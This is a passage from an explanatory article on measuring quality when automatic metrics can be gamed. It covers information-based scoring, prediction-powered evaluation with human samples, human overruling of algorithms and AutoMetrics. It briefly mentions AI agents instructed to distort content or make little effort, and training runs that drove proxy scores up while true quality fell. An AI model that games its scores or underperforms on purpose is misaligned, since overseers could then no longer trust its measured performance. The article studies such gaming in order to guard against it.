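Random guessing scores 0 and perfect recognition scores 1. A model that recognises 90% of the true pairs and rejects 80% of the false ones scores 0.7.

They tested this on two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one of peer reviews. For each, they instructed AI agents in about 30 ways. Some did the task faithfully, some changed only the style, and others distorted the content or made little effort. The researchers then checked how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response, where guessing would give 50%. With the information score, this happened 70% to 77% of the time in translation and summarisation. When the same model was given the source and asked to judge quality, the figure was 54% to 68%. On peer reviews, the information score reached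 54%, close to chance.

That comparison may put the quality judge at a disadvantage, because it tests the scoring of pairs, which the information score was built for. Robertson and Koyejo also measured how widely each method separated the good-faith agents from the problematic ones. By this measure, the quality judge did well in nine of the ten datasets when given the source, and it beat the information score in two of those nine.

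The tampering tests used only summaries of Reddit posts. The four changes were altering the letter case, imposing a standard format, padding the text and inserting repeated patterns. In the worst case, the information score's result fell from 77% to 71%. The quality judge fell from 54% to about 51%, but it was already so close to chance that it could not fall much further. The information scores themselves rose slightly under all four changes. Under the theorem, such changes should not increase the true amount of shared information, but a language model only estimates that amount. It may overestimate how closely two texts are related when they share the same odd formatting.

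The choice of information measure also affects how many samples are needed. Robertson and Koyejo proved a limit on how much information any method can certify from a sample when the distribution of responses is unknown. For the standard measure, which has no maximum, certifying ten more units (nats) takes about 150 times as many samples. Their own measure avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 1.

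The guarantee also depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the two contributors' responses are unrelated apart from the task they share. Two referees who agree on a code word would break this assumption, as would two AI reviewers with the same habits of phrasing. The language model's probability estimates must also be accurate, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is a strong requirement.

Even a perfect version would measure information, which is only part of quality. A referee who wrote "strong" wherever they meant "weak" would give just as much information to a model that had learned the pattern. If only one referee notices an incorrect proof, as happened in the NeurIPS trials, that referee gets no credit for it, because the other review doesn't mention the error. The approach is therefore better suited to summaries and translations, where competent people should largely agree, than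 to work whose value lies in seeing what others missed.

### Correcting a metric with a human sample

All these defences try to keep a score accurate, whereas prediction-powered evaluation measures any bias in the score. A metric scores every item, people judge a random sample, and evaluators use the difference between the metric's scores and the human judgements on that sample to correct the metric's result for the rest. In August 2026, Gao and colleagues adapted the method to compare translation systems.

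Suppose an organiser wants to know how much better system A is than system B. Both translate the same passages. On each passage, the gap is A's score minus B's. The estimate is:

estimated gap = λ × M(unjudged) + H(judged) − λ × M(judged)

M(unjudged) is the metric's average gap on the passages that nobody has judged. H(judged) is the average human gap on the sample, and M(judged) is the metric's average gap on that sample. λ sets how much the metric counts, and if it is 0, only the human judgements count.

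For example, suppose people judge 100 passages and put A ahead by 3 points. The metric puts A ahead by 5 points on those passages, but only 4 on the thousands of others, so the sample seems to favour A slightly. If λ is 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 × 4 + 3 − 0.6 × 5, or 2.4 points.

The metric's bias cancels out. If the metric gave A an undeserved 10 points on every passage, both metric averages would rise by 10 and the estimate would stay at 2.4. The bias can also vary between passages. As long as the sample is random, the metric will on average be wrong by the same amount on the judged passages as on the others.

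The best value of λ, for L judged and U unjudged passages, is:

λ = covariance of human and metric gaps / (variance of metric gaps × (1 + L/U))

A metric unrelated to human judgement gets a λ of 0, so it does no harm, while one that tends to be wrong in a consistent way gets a negative λ and can still be useful.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, adding human judgements corrected the overconfident intervals of GEMBA, the LLM-based metric. The combined 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human judgements alone.

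### How much human work this saves

If r is the correlation between the human and metric gaps, the share of human judgements that the method saves at the same precision is:

r² × U / (L + U)

When there are many more unjudged passages than judged ones, the saving in human judgements is close to r². A correlation of 0.7 saves 49%, so a study that needed 1,000 human judgements would need about 510. If gaming then cuts the correlation to 0.3, the saving falls to 9% and the study needs about 910. The estimate remains unbiased, so gaming mostly just increases the number of judgements an organiser needs. An organiser who relied on the metric alone might announce the wrong winner.

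The savings on real translations are modest. This table shows the metric that saved the most on each of the six datasets, with the older metric BLEU for comparison.

| Dataset | Best metric | Saving | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX-XL | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX-XXL | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
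| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

These figures slightly overstate the likely savings, since an organiser would have to choose among 25 to 35 metrics before knowing which would save the most. How well a metric ranks systems is a poor guide to how much it will save. On the Japanese data, the metric XLsim had the highest correlation with human judgement when scores were averaged for each system, at 0.987, but it saved only 5.6%. Averages can agree well even when individual scores hardly do, as with citation counts and university departments.

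Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found much the same in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They tested an earlier form of the method on summaries and answers to questions, using 10,000 human judgements, and it reduced the number of judgements needed by 7% to 13%. The comparison is loose because they estimated one system's score at a time instead of the gap between two. Still, eight years of better metrics seem to have raised the savings only a little.

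Part of the reason is that gaps are harder to predict than scores. A metric may give both translations of a difficult passage low scores, which helps it predict each human score but not the difference between them. On the Chinese-to-English data, the metrics' correlation averaged 0.34 with the scores of individual systems and only 0.17 with the gaps. Having both systems translate the same passages was still worthwhile, because using separate passages for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

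Noisy human judges limit the savings too. In the analysis by Chaganty and colleagues, the saving is:

ρ² / (1 + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the average verdict of an unlimited number of judges, and γ is the variance among judges' verdicts on the same item divided by the variance in quality between items. For most of the questions they asked, γ was close to 1. At that level, even a perfect metric would save only half the work, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would save 12.5%. They proved that no other unbiased method can do better in the worst case with the same metric and judges.

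Asking annotators better questions might make their judgements less noisy. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct a summary instead of rating it, annotator noise (γ) fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But a correction cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15, so corrections were not necessarily the cheaper way to reach a given precision.

### What the sample must be like

The correction works only if the judged items are a random sample of the items the metric is scoring now. Suppose a metric overstated A's lead by 2 points when people judged the sample, but now overstates it by 10 because A's developer has learned to game the metric. With a λ of 0.6, an organiser who reuses the old sample will overestimate the lead by 0.6 × (10 − 2), or 4.8 points. Letting developers choose which items people judge would have a similar effect. So would telling them the choice in advance, because they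 could take more care over those items.

The judges must also resist gaming, because the method treats their average verdict as the truth. If they accept persuasive wrong answers, the corrected estimate will count those answers as correct. Bias from conflicts of interest will also carry into the estimate, so an institution may need to change who pays the judges, as in Gujarat, before relying on their sample.

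A very small sample can mislead even when it is random. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons of two equally good systems with 20 judged items. The standard test should produce a false winner 5% of the time, but in the worst case it did so 12.3% of the time, because 20 items are too few to estimate λ and the variances well. They recommend replacing it with a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the gaps at random to estimate how large a lead chance alone would produce. Its error rate stayed at about 5% in the simulations, though it assumes the gaps are spread symmetrically around their average.

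The method also corrects only averages. A platform can use it to learn how much its metric overrates a supplier or a type of page, but not to identify which of a million pages is overrated. TrustRank extended a few human verdicts to individual sites, but without any guarantee that the results were unbiased.

The highest scorers usually matter most for a search engine or an employer, and gaming tends to be concentrated among them, but a plain random sample contains few of them. One remedy is to sample the top more heavily. A platform might have people judge one in ten of its top-ranked items and one in a thousand of the rest. To estimate an overall average, it then has to give each judged item from the lower group a hundred times the weight of one from the top group, because top items are overrepresented in the sample.

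### Letting people overrule the score

Instead of judging a sample, people can see the score for every item and overrule it when they disagree. This may not be safer, even though each item gets both judgements. Hoffman and colleagues found that hiring managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something.

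Combining people with an AI system tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. If so, overruling a metric should be more useful once gaming has made it less accurate than its users, although the review did not test that.

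People also differ greatly in how well they overrule algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. An average over all the judges would have hidden this minority. An institution that records every exception and checks how it turned out can find such people and let only them overrule the algorithm.

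### Building a metric from 80 judgements

A small set of human judgements can also help create a metric where none exists. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a description of the task and some human feedback, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. A language model proposes criteria and writes instructions for LLM judges to apply them. The system adds promising candidates from a collection of 48 existing metrics, then uses a regression to select the judges and metrics that predict the human feedback and to weight them. By default it keeps up to five.

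On the three datasets large enough to test this, accuracy levelled off at about 80 judgements. Ryan and colleagues recommend using only the newly written criteria when there are fewer than that, because an existing metric can match a few judgements by luck.

The resulting metrics predicted human feedback better, as measured by rank correlation, than a plain LLM judge did on all five main tasks when both used the model Qwen3-32B.

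| Task | AutoMetrics | Plain LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Product descriptions | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Code suggestions | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Travel plans | 0.37 | 0.28 |

These correlations are modest. Ignoring ties, a metric with a correlation of 0.38 puts a pair of items in the same order as people 69% of the time, and one with 0.15 does so about 57% of the time. The method also failed on travel plans with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, where its correlation was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for the plain judge. That dataset had only 72 items in all. A metric built with one language model became less accurate when another model ran it, so an owner who changes models should rebuild the metric.

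Ryan and colleagues tested whether a developer could safely optimise for such a metric. They used it to improve the instructions of an AI agent that handled airline customers' requests. The agent's success rate on new tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Optimising for the true measure of success raised it to 68%, and the gap between the two results could be due to chance. But they had built the metric from the true results of 200 attempts at the training tasks, and a developer with a subjective task would not have such results. Rewriting an agent's instructions is also a much weaker form of optimisation than the long training runs that drove proxy scores up while true quality fell.

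They also used a language model to make answers worse, and their metrics gave the worse versions lower scores in 81% to 98% of cases. This shows that the metrics can detect ordinary faults, but not how they would score an answer written to exploit them.

A developer can guard against that risk by combining such a metric with prediction-powered evaluation. The developer needs a fresh random sample of human judgements to correct the metric, because the regression was already fitted to the judgements used to build it. If human ratings and metric scores both follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.32 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.48. A metric that accurate would save roughly 23% of the human work in estimating a single system's average score.
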